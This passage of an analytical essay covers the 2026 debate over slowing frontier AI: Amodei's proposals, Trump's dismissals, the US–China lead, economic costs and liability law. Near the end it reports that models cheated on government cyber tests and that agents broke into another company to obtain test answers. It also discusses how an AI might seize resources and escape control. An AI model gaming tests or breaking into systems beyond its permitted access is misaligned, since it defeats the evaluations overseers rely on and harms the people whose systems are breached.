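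Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says. His argument is about money and power. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble that of the auditor Arthur Andersen with the energy company Enron, whose accounts it approved until Enron collapsed. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

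The objection is right about the voluntary arrangement. If the evaluators found something embarrassing, Anthropic could dismiss them, and the only penalty would be bad publicity. That would matter to a company that markets itself as more responsible than its competitors, but a company under enough pressure might accept it.

Before a government can fine a lab for reckless training, it needs people who can see that training, and in September 2026 hardly anyone outside the labs could. Voluntary evaluators can work out what access they need and which questions to ask before a law makes their role compulsory. Amodei asked governments to require such evaluators at other frontier labs, and in June he had called for government power to block dangerous models. Karpf is wrong that Amodei simply wants the industry to regulate itself, though Karpf has reason to be wary of rules that resemble what Anthropic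 already does.

Enron is also a better example of financial conflicts of interest than of a lack of government compulsion. American law required Enron to have an independent audit, but the audit failed anyway, partly because the auditor, Andersen, earned large fees from Enron. METR's refusal to take AI companies' money addresses part of this problem, but not the gap in pay. Bank regulators' staff also face the temptation of higher pay, and Congress bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from joining a bank they supervised. Embedded evaluators would need a similar rule.

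### The November essay and what Anthropic had done by then

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. This time he was mainly writing about law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for frontier labs based on five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing by outsiders
- embedded evaluators
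- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier

Amodei's most original proposal was the speed limit, under which a lab that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block risky training. In June he had wanted it to block only risky releases. He still considered a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thought it was possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it was not possible.

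Much of this answers Karpf. Evaluators would have legal authority, and Amodei insisted that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable in court if it fails to take reasonable care. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In October 2025 Anthropic had said it would prefer a single federal standard, so he was now asking for more regulation of his own company than before. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

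By the time the essay appeared, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September. It had also paused some model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Two other measures concerned speed.

Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it was giving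 up about half of it. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the same page, thought Anthropic was giving up more than time, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

The company also adopted a short version of the speed limit as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety research in the meantime, which gives safety researchers a small head start. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

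Häggström was nearly speechless at how little this was. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal that the driver slow from 90 kilometers per hour to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had said could make a great difference. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models would keep working during each wait.

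By Amodei's own standard, the proposed law might allow roughly enough time, but Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, which he called a "first small step", would not. A company that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead to one that did not wait at all. That risk is a good argument for a law, but it also gives every lab a reason to race.

Investors did not seem to think the new measures were much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, according to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have started training in November without the new policy. Its embedded evaluators might be able to, if their access is as good as Amodei promised, and they are free to publish the answer.

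## Trump's rejection of a slowdown, 13 to 15 September 2026

Trump was on a weekend trip to Ireland when Amodei published his essay. Over the next two days he went from conceding that AI needed some rules to calling the danger a hoax and warning "Traitors" to beware.

### Doonbeg and the flight home, September 13

On Sunday, September 13, Trump was at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, for the Irish Open when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen".

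Trump did not say who the "negative forces" were. Shortly after 3 p.m. Irish time, the French news agency AFP used the phrase in a headline, *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026), and took it to mean the people who had urged companies to slow down. The most prominent of them that weekend were the heads of AI companies.

In response to the reporter's two-part question, Trump made clear that he did not want the industry to slow down. He accepted that there would be some regulation, but named no rule that he would support. He also suggested that winning the race would help to deal with the risks of AI, which implies that he accepts there are some.

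On the flight back to Washington, a reporter asked Trump whether he was trying to minimize those risks. "I'm not downplaying," he said, and predicted that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot". Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases, might have agreed. Trump had not yet denied that the risks existed, but he and Amodei disagreed about how serious they might be and whether anyone should slow down to avoid them.

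Trump may also have had a diplomatic reason for refusing to slow down. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due at the White House later that month, and AI was likely to come up. If Trump had just asked American companies to hold back, he would have had less to offer Xi in return for Chinese restraint.

### The "guardrails" post, September 14

By 10:13 on Monday morning, Washington time, Trump had posted a much angrier message on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes most of it. Trump wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America has one "in spades". He said his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad, or potentially bad, "things". The only person he named was "Dario (Anthropic!)", who he said was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

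Trump added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He alleged "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and wrote that only China was happy about it. He warned "Traitors" to "BEWARE!", which Scribner took as a message to AI's critics. Calling for a slowdown does not meet the US Constitution's definition of treason, which is making war on the United States or helping its enemies.

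On Sunday Trump had conceded that the government could put "guardrails" in place. On Monday he dropped that concession, putting the word in quotation marks and offering himself as the alternative. The White House did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment, so it did not clarify whether he still wanted some regulation.

### The "HOAX" post, Google and Xi

Later on Monday, Trump wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He compared it to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). In the same post he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

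Trump seems to have meant this as a jibe at the executives' business sense, but it does little to help his side's argument. Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. The administration can't consistently argue that the same rules would both enrich Anthropic and ruin it. If the rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them, those companies are not asking in order to make money, and their executives are more believable when they say they are frightened.

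Trump made two factual claims in the post without support. He wrote that Xi had recently announced that China would not hold AI back, but did not say where Xi had announced this. He also wrote that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Trump was "not happy about this" and wanted the company to reconsider.

Google had indeed announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data center sites the week before. Trump cited nothing from Google to show that American permits were the reason. Companies have other reasons to build data centers abroad, such as cheap power or nearby customers. Even if he was right about Google's motive, slow permits are a problem for the government to fix, and it could do so without assuming that AI is harmless.

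### The call to Jensen Huang

On Monday morning Trump also called Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, during Huang's onstage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The summit is run by the hosts of the *All-In* podcast, who include Sacks. Huang put the president on speakerphone. Trump joked that Huang could design the world's most complex computer chip but "can't figure out how to put you on speaker", according to Stanciuc's *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (2026).

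Trump told Huang that robots and AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He said opposition to AI suited people who did not want America to succeed, and suggested they might be "political people" or China. Huang promised, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the crowd applauded.

Much of the call was about building data centers. Trump said they make people and states wealthy, and he criticized states that refuse permits for them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) quotes him calling AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and "bigger than the internet". Nvidia has profited more than any other company from data center construction. Its shares fell 3.4% that day, as investors worried that a slowdown in AI development would reduce spending.

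Huang's view was more complicated than his remarks on the phone call. At the same event, he praised Jacob Coxon for having "great courage" and said organizations should take whistleblowers seriously. He dismissed predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science" and thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. But he advised any AI company that feels "out of control" to slow down or pause, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*.

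That is further than Trump went. Several senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI had just written that they did not know how to control what they were building, so by Huang's test their employers had some reason to slow down. Huang did not address the problem Coxon and Amodei had both described, that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a competitor.

Huang had been more cynical the week before, at a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco. He suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" The calls for a slowdown had not come from security firms, though those firms can profit from fear of hackers.

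### The afternoon posts

Trump returned to the subject on Monday afternoon, writing that the people who say AI will destroy the world and data centers are bad for a neighborhood "are the same people" who had recently predicted that climate change would destroy the world. *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax* (Eastman, 2026), a sympathetic article on a conservative site, quotes the post in full.

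Three more posts followed within 20 minutes. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026), from a site on the left, gives their order:

- AI's critics were "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", and people would soon find out whom they were working for.
- Trump was "the Hoax Buster" and was now breaking the hoax that AI would take over and "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He called this "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or global warming.
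- The people behind all these hoaxes were "Radical Left Dumocrats, who never give up, but seldom win". He hoped that voters had "seen the light".

Eastman counts the "Hoax Buster" message as Trump's fifth about AI that day, so the last was at least his sixth. None of the main warnings that month involved marching robots. Amodei gave the example of a network of hijacked computers, and Coxon complained that companies were racing to build something they might not be able to control.

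The last post also wrongly treated concern about AI as a Democratic cause. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had voiced alarm a few days earlier, and Musk had sided with Amodei. The partisan framing was convenient for Trump because the midterm elections were less than two months away and Barack Obama had told Democrats the week before to make AI a campaign issue.

### What Trump was claiming

Trump ran several claims together, and a reader could accept one of them and reject the rest.

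Trump's boldest claim was that the danger from AI is not real. He supported it by listing other things he considers hoaxes, and gave no reasons based on how AI works or how well people can control it. If he were right about all of them, that would be a reason to distrust people who believed in them, but not much of a reason to distrust Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to find out whether AI systems can be controlled, or Jakub Pachocki, who directs OpenAI's research.

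Trump also claimed that existing powers are enough. This claim is better supported, since in June the government took two frontier models off the market without any new law. Sacks likewise argued that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI themselves, without a regulatory framework. But Trump did not say when the government would use its powers or what a company must do to avoid them. A safeguard should work no matter who is president. If the safeguard is one president's intelligence, it ends with his term and depends on his recognizing a danger that he had just called a hoax.

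Trump made his claim about China in three forms, each stronger than the last. In Ireland he said that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. That is a serious argument, and it does not depend on anyone having bad motives. On Monday morning he wrote that China was happy about the opposition to AI. By the afternoon he was writing that the critics worked for people who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind". He gave no evidence for this accusation and promised only that people would find out soon.

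On the same Monday, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, criticized the calls for a slowdown and said that "fear-mongering" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The public evidence available that day therefore suggested that China's government was not happy about the calls, contrary to Trump's claim, although governments sometimes condemn in public what they welcome in private. Trump may have had Guo's remark in mind when he wrote about Xi's announcement, but a spokesperson's complaint about fear-mongering is not a promise by Xi to let AI develop unhindered.

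Trump had first used the China argument against opponents of data centers. On August 31, eight days before Coxon resigned, he wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". He called data centers a "golden goose" and said China would exploit the movement against them, The National (2026) reported. Two weeks later he used the same argument against people who feared that AI would escape human control.

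This helps to explain why he kept mentioning AI and data centers together, but he was treating two groups that want different things as one. People who oppose a data center are usually worried about farmland, water and electricity bills, and may not care about superintelligence at all. Amodei, Altman and Musk need data centers to train their models, and the slowdown Amodei proposed would have let that training continue.

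### What the government had stopped Anthropic from doing

Trump also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things, but he did not say what they were. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported this claim alongside two documented actions: the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk and the temporary ban on its models.

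The Pentagon's action doesn't fit the claim well. The government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to permit two military uses of Claude. The Pentagon also feared that the company might interfere with Claude during an operation, but this had not happened. Judge Lin had already ruled against the measures in the case before her.

The ban of June 12 fits better, because officials then feared that people could misuse Anthropic's models for cyberattacks. Trump's words also point to it. In an interview published on June 19, Marc Caputo of Axios (2026) asked him whether Anthropic or its chief executive threatened national security. Trump replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." The Commerce Department had acted exactly a week before the interview was published.

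If Trump meant the ban, he could fairly say that his government had kept two models away from possible attackers for less than three weeks, but that does not amount to catching Anthropic in wrongdoing. The ban is also hard to reconcile with the rest of what he wrote that day, because his officials had treated a frontier model as dangerous enough to withdraw. He could consistently argue that hackers are a real danger and an AI takeover is not, but he did not draw that distinction, and "all other things bad" in the "HOAX" post seems to rule it out.

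Trump also stopped treating Amodei as an enemy. On September 27, less than two weeks after the "perfect little angel" post, he told reporters at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland that he was about to have dinner with Amodei (Finley, 2026, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*).

### The first political responses

Vance backed the president and spoke of a "Trojan horse", implying that the push for regulation had a hidden purpose. This was a milder version of Trump's charge that the critics were working for somebody else. Vance's support was unsurprising because he had long opposed heavy regulation.

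Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also sided with Trump, though his remarks on Sunday had been closer to a compromise. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but did not want to give up America's lead over China, which he considered a matter of national security. He said "we don't need everybody to panic right now" and proposed calling the industry's leaders to "one big meeting", an idea he said he had discussed with Trump.

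Johnson's position is hard to reconcile with Trump's posts the next day. Johnson wanted safety measures to keep AI from running away, which suggests he thought it might. He agreed with Trump about China and the mood of the country, but he did not call the danger a hoax, and he described action on AI as a top priority for Congress.

The White House had also sent mixed messages on Sunday. Kevin Hassett, who directs its National Economic Council, expected officials responsible for cybersecurity, science and technology to meet that week to discuss what to do next. He thought Trump would also want to hear from members of Congress, some of whom were alarmed at the speed of AI development. These expectations suggested that Hassett took the issue seriously, which conflicted with Trump's description of it as a hoax. Either Hassett did not know what Trump was about to write, or he expected the work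 to continue regardless.

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called on Congress to take "decisive action now" to slow the pace of AI development, as the companies' chief executives had recommended. He criticized Republican leaders for letting members go home for late September, and said that AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met on Tuesday, September 15. Neither he nor Johnson said what a law should contain.

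The companies did not back down immediately. ABC News, citing an anonymous source, reported that Altman had met Trump in Dallas the week before, during the Republicans' midterm convention. Over the weekend Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which came close to directly rejecting Trump's argument about winning. He also said the labs would need the government's help with international coordination. On Monday, while Trump was posting, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.

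## The case against a slowdown and the replies to it

Trump gave almost no reasons for calling the danger a hoax, but other opponents of a slowdown made better arguments. David Sacks, JD Vance and Jensen Huang made arguments that do not depend on calling anyone a traitor, as did some critics of the AI companies who have a low opinion of Trump. The argument about China is the hardest to answer.

### China and the American lead

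The United States leads China in AI by only months. If AI soon speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, so a slowdown would use up the lead when it matters most. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in September that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the models with which America is racing China. These companies therefore have a lot to lose if China catches up. They and Trump disagree about how much of the lead the country can give up for safety.

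Estimates of the lead depend on what people measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also calculates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

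Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages are consistent with Epoch's figures because strong models' scores bunch together near the top of a test, where the last few points can take months to gain.

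It is also unclear whether China is closing the gap with the United States. A Johns Hopkins researcher called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thought it might widen to nine months by late November because of export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and an American crackdown on copying.

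The American lead looks larger in at least one dangerous skill, cyberattacks. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot that had just ranked third in the world for general ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at cyberattacks than the newest frontier models. It could not carry out the hardest kinds of attack in the test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the rest, which is a good reason not to want Moonshot in the lead.

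If the lead is seven months and American labs work at half speed for six months, they make three months' worth of progress while Chinese labs make six, and the lead shrinks to four months. This assumes that Chinese labs would advance just as fast whatever the Americans did, which is doubtful. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, people and data from what those labs get from America through smuggled chips, espionage and, most importantly, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

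If half of Chinese progress depends on American models, that half slows down when the American labs do. Chinese labs then make four and a half months of progress instead of six, and the lead shrinks by only a month and a half. In general:

lead lost = months of delay × share of Chinese progress that does not depend on American models

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American models | Lead after six months at half speed | Lead after two years at half speed |
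|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | China leads by 5 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 1 month |
| All | 7 months | 7 months |

Two years at half speed would give safety researchers one extra year, the minimum Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. It could also erase America's whole lead, unless Chinese labs depend heavily on American ones or slow down too. A delay of a few months would not erase it, nor would Anthropic's six-week postponement of training its next model. The China argument is therefore a strong objection to the slowdown Amodei says may be necessary, but not to anything the companies have done so far.

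Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American models. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other things.

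Even if Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, the table is too optimistic about a short slowdown, because a lab that is seven months behind still has seven months of American work to copy. The United States would do better to stop the copying than to rely on it. If American models account for half of Chinese progress and Washington cut off access to them, Chinese labs would progress at half speed, and American labs could also slow to half speed without losing any of their lead.

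### Beijing's reaction

A joint slowdown would solve the problem, but China's first response was hostile. On September 14, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun complained of fear-mongering, condemned "confrontation and vicious competition," and called for everyone to work together on AI. A day earlier, the state-run Global Times had dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

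The newspaper was objecting to containment, not to slower development. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's access to computing power. This is a difficulty for Amodei's plan because the restrictions that make an American slowdown feasible also give China a reason not to join it.

China's leaders have their own reasons to worry about AI. In a September 13 article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use it to spread political rumors cheaply and on a large scale. He called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Cowhig (2026) translated the opening of the article in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*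 and described the threat more bluntly, as one to the Communist Party's leadership and governing position. Chen also named Claude and GPT as models that could help hackers. He wanted a platform to monitor AI risks and specific laws on AI research and use.

Chen worried that people might use AI against the Party. The reported parts of his article do not discuss AI escaping human control. He also called AI a strategic industry, with innovation as its "primary driving force" and security as a "baseline requirement". A government that thinks this way has good reason to accept limits on some uses of AI, but little reason to slow development while its country is behind.

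### Growth and the stock market

The economic case against a slowdown rests on how much the American economy now depends on AI. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford index figures reported by Caixin Global. That is about 1% of the country's annual output. In 2025 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software, which made up 4% of the economy, had accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

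Those two estimates are more than a year old, and Furman's is easy to misread because he thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. Still, many pensions depend on investors' belief that AI will keep improving.

Amodei's proposed slowdown would not stop most of this activity. Labs would still train models and need data centers, and businesses would keep learning to use the models they already have. The productivity gains of 14% to 50% in the Stanford index came from existing models.

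A delay would still have a cost. If progress at the frontier added one percentage point a year to the growth of a $30 trillion economy, a generous assumption, a three-month delay would leave annual output about 0.25%, or $75 billion, lower than it would have been. Amodei had warned of an attack on the internet that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $300 billion, the delay would have to lower the chance of such an attack by 25 percentage points to offset one year of lost output, which is a lot to expect of three months.

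The calculation is very different if human survival is at stake. Federal agencies writing safety rules typically value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that price, a delay costing $75 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone in the United States dies by about one in 60,000. No one can prove that a three-month delay would reduce the risk that much, but rejecting it on economic grounds requires believing that the danger is close to zero or that the extra time would be almost useless.

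Share prices are not a reliable guide to the economic damage from a slowdown. Anthropic's share price rose on the day Amodei disclosed the company's training delay. A long slowdown might well cause a crash, but so might a serious accident.

### Slowing down alone

On September 13 Sacks wrote that he would support the labs if their unreleased models scared them into slowing down, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as Garekar reported. He said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He also rejected giving them an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

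Sacks has a point, since Anthropic later postponed a training run without a law or agreement requiring it, and could have done so earlier. If a company says its product might kill everyone but keeps developing it because its competitors do the same, it is open to the charge that it doesn't fully believe its own warning.

The usual reply is that each lab fears losing to the others. Two labs might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But if each would most like to race while the other slows down, and least like to slow down while the other races, then each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. Game theory calls this the prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions do not solve it, because a lab that slows down by itself gets its worst outcome. A law that penalizes racing can solve it by making racing less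 attractive.

The labs may be in a slightly better position than this. A lab that believes a race could end in human extinction might prefer a joint slowdown even to winning. It would still race if it expected its rivals to, but it would stop if it could be sure that they had stopped. Such labs mainly need reliable information about each other, which embedded evaluators could supply. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators suggests that OpenAI may be such a lab, but its decision in August to begin training a much stronger model, ten days after pausing some of its work on safety grounds, suggests otherwise.

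The fear of falling behind is realistic. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. A lab that released no new model for two months could drop as far.

Sacks's advice also has a legal problem, because competitors who "agree" not to build something can be sued over it. Five days after he gave the advice, four consumers sued the AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Sacks is right that a broad waiver might protect a cartel, but that is an argument for a narrow waiver or a law that sets the limits directly, neither of which he wanted.

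Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with the argument about China. In January he worried that America could "lose the AI race" with "1,200 different AI laws in the states", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). A lab that slows down voluntarily gives China as much time as one that slows down because the law requires it. If Sacks was content in September for the two leading labs to slow down, he either thought America could still win the race or did not expect them to do it.

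### Regulatory capture and Anthropic's listing

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture built on Vance's argument that heavy regulation favors incumbents. In August 2026 Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

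Amodei repeated on X that month that the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies, measured by revenue or training spending, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026).

This protects start-ups, but not a company that has just outgrown the exemption. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04% from one that earns $50 billion. A pact to slow all labs equally would also tend to freeze their ranking, with Anthropic near the top, and spare them the expense of an all-out race. Critics of Trump can find this suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called the president a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

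The policies Anthropic has supported are more reassuring. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*, it was the only major AI company to publicly back California's SB 53, while OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". If the law favored the largest companies, more of them should have wanted it. Sacks also claimed that Anthropic was using Democratic states to "backdoor Woke AI". But SB 53 is hard to describe as woke, since it requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explains.

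The rules that Amodei proposed in November would burden Anthropic more. His speed limit would first restrict whichever lab had just trained a much stronger model, which in recent months has often been Anthropic, and would give that lab's rivals time to catch up. After the withdrawals in June, Anthropic also knows what it would mean to let the government block its training runs.

Another accusation is that the warnings were publicity for Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went public on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The shares closed their first day up 17%, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

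So the warnings did not frighten investors away, and they may have convinced some people that Anthropic's technology was very powerful, though nobody can know how the sale would have gone without them. But the theory that the warnings were advertising does not explain why Amodei was already supporting state AI laws in 2025, well before the company filed to go public, or why Altman called for a slowdown in the same interview in which he ruled out a listing that year. It also fits badly with Anthropic announcing its training delay on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading. If the company held the news back until investors had paid, as a cynic might suspect, then slowing down was bad news rather than an advertisement.

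People at Anthropic may well want rules both because they are frightened and because the rules would suit them. Lawmakers can assess each rule without settling their motives, by asking who would have to obey it, where the exemption ends and who chooses the evaluators. Constantin reported that Sacks questioned METR's independence. A law could address that concern by having the government, rather than the labs, appoint evaluators.

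### What existing law can reach

Trump thought the government already had enough power over AI companies. Sacks relied more on product liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the product does. He told the labs that they faced "massive" liability if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that they should stop asking for an approval process that would replace that liability.

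| Law | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Harm that a defective product has already done | Harm too great for the company to pay for |
| Computer crime law | People who break into systems on purpose | AI agents that break in without instructions |
| Export controls | Models that people abroad could use | Any general standard of safety |
| California's SB 53 | Secrecy about safety, and the treatment of whistleblowers | How fast companies build more capable models |

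Liability does not require officials to understand a model before its release, and it gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. A developer worth $1.75 trillion has an expected loss of at most $17.5 billion, so it will spend far too little on prevention. Lawsuits would also be impossible if the harm were human extinction.

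American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. From December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as Europe reaching Sacks's conclusion, but that is only half right, because the EU also has its AI Act, which puts duties on developers before anything goes wrong. Amodei wants both kinds of law in America, so he is not asking for approval to replace liability.

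The gaps are widest in military and intelligence work. No statute covers autonomous weapons, and no regulation sets standards for surveillance with AI, as the technology newsletter Platformer noted during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Federal law also does not require a lab to test a model that it uses only to build the next one, the situation that worries Amodei and Pachocki most.

### Whether the danger is real

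The other arguments hardly matter if the danger is imaginary. Sacks said, "I think this is becoming a panic," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), and Huang took much the same view.

The evidence from 2026 gives some support to the case against a slowdown. The International AI Safety Report did not find current systems capable of causing a loss of control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did little damage. Nobody has derived the estimates of a 10% chance of extinction from a tested theory.

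Much of the evidence against the sceptics comes from AI companies, which makes people suspicious of it. But the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has no commercial stake in AI, reported in July that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability. So the behavior that OpenAI disclosed that same week was not limited to one company or one badly designed test. The finding is also a problem for sceptics because tests are the main way of finding out whether a model is safe, and their results mean less if the models cheat.

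Sceptics can fairly answer that cheating on a test is very different from wanting to rule the world. But an AI system could take power without wanting it, because computers, money and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any task. The agents in July broke into another company because it had the answers. We don't know whether a more capable system that behaved the same way could get past people determined to stop it. The summer's incidents don't show this, because those systems were not capable enough to try.

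The sceptics' strongest evidence thus concerns how weak AI is now, and it goes out of date quickly. Since the first models that reason step by step appeared in September 2024, frontier models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. The conclusion that AI systems are too weak to escape control therefore needs to be rechecked every few months.

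## The campaign against effective altruism, from mid-September 2026

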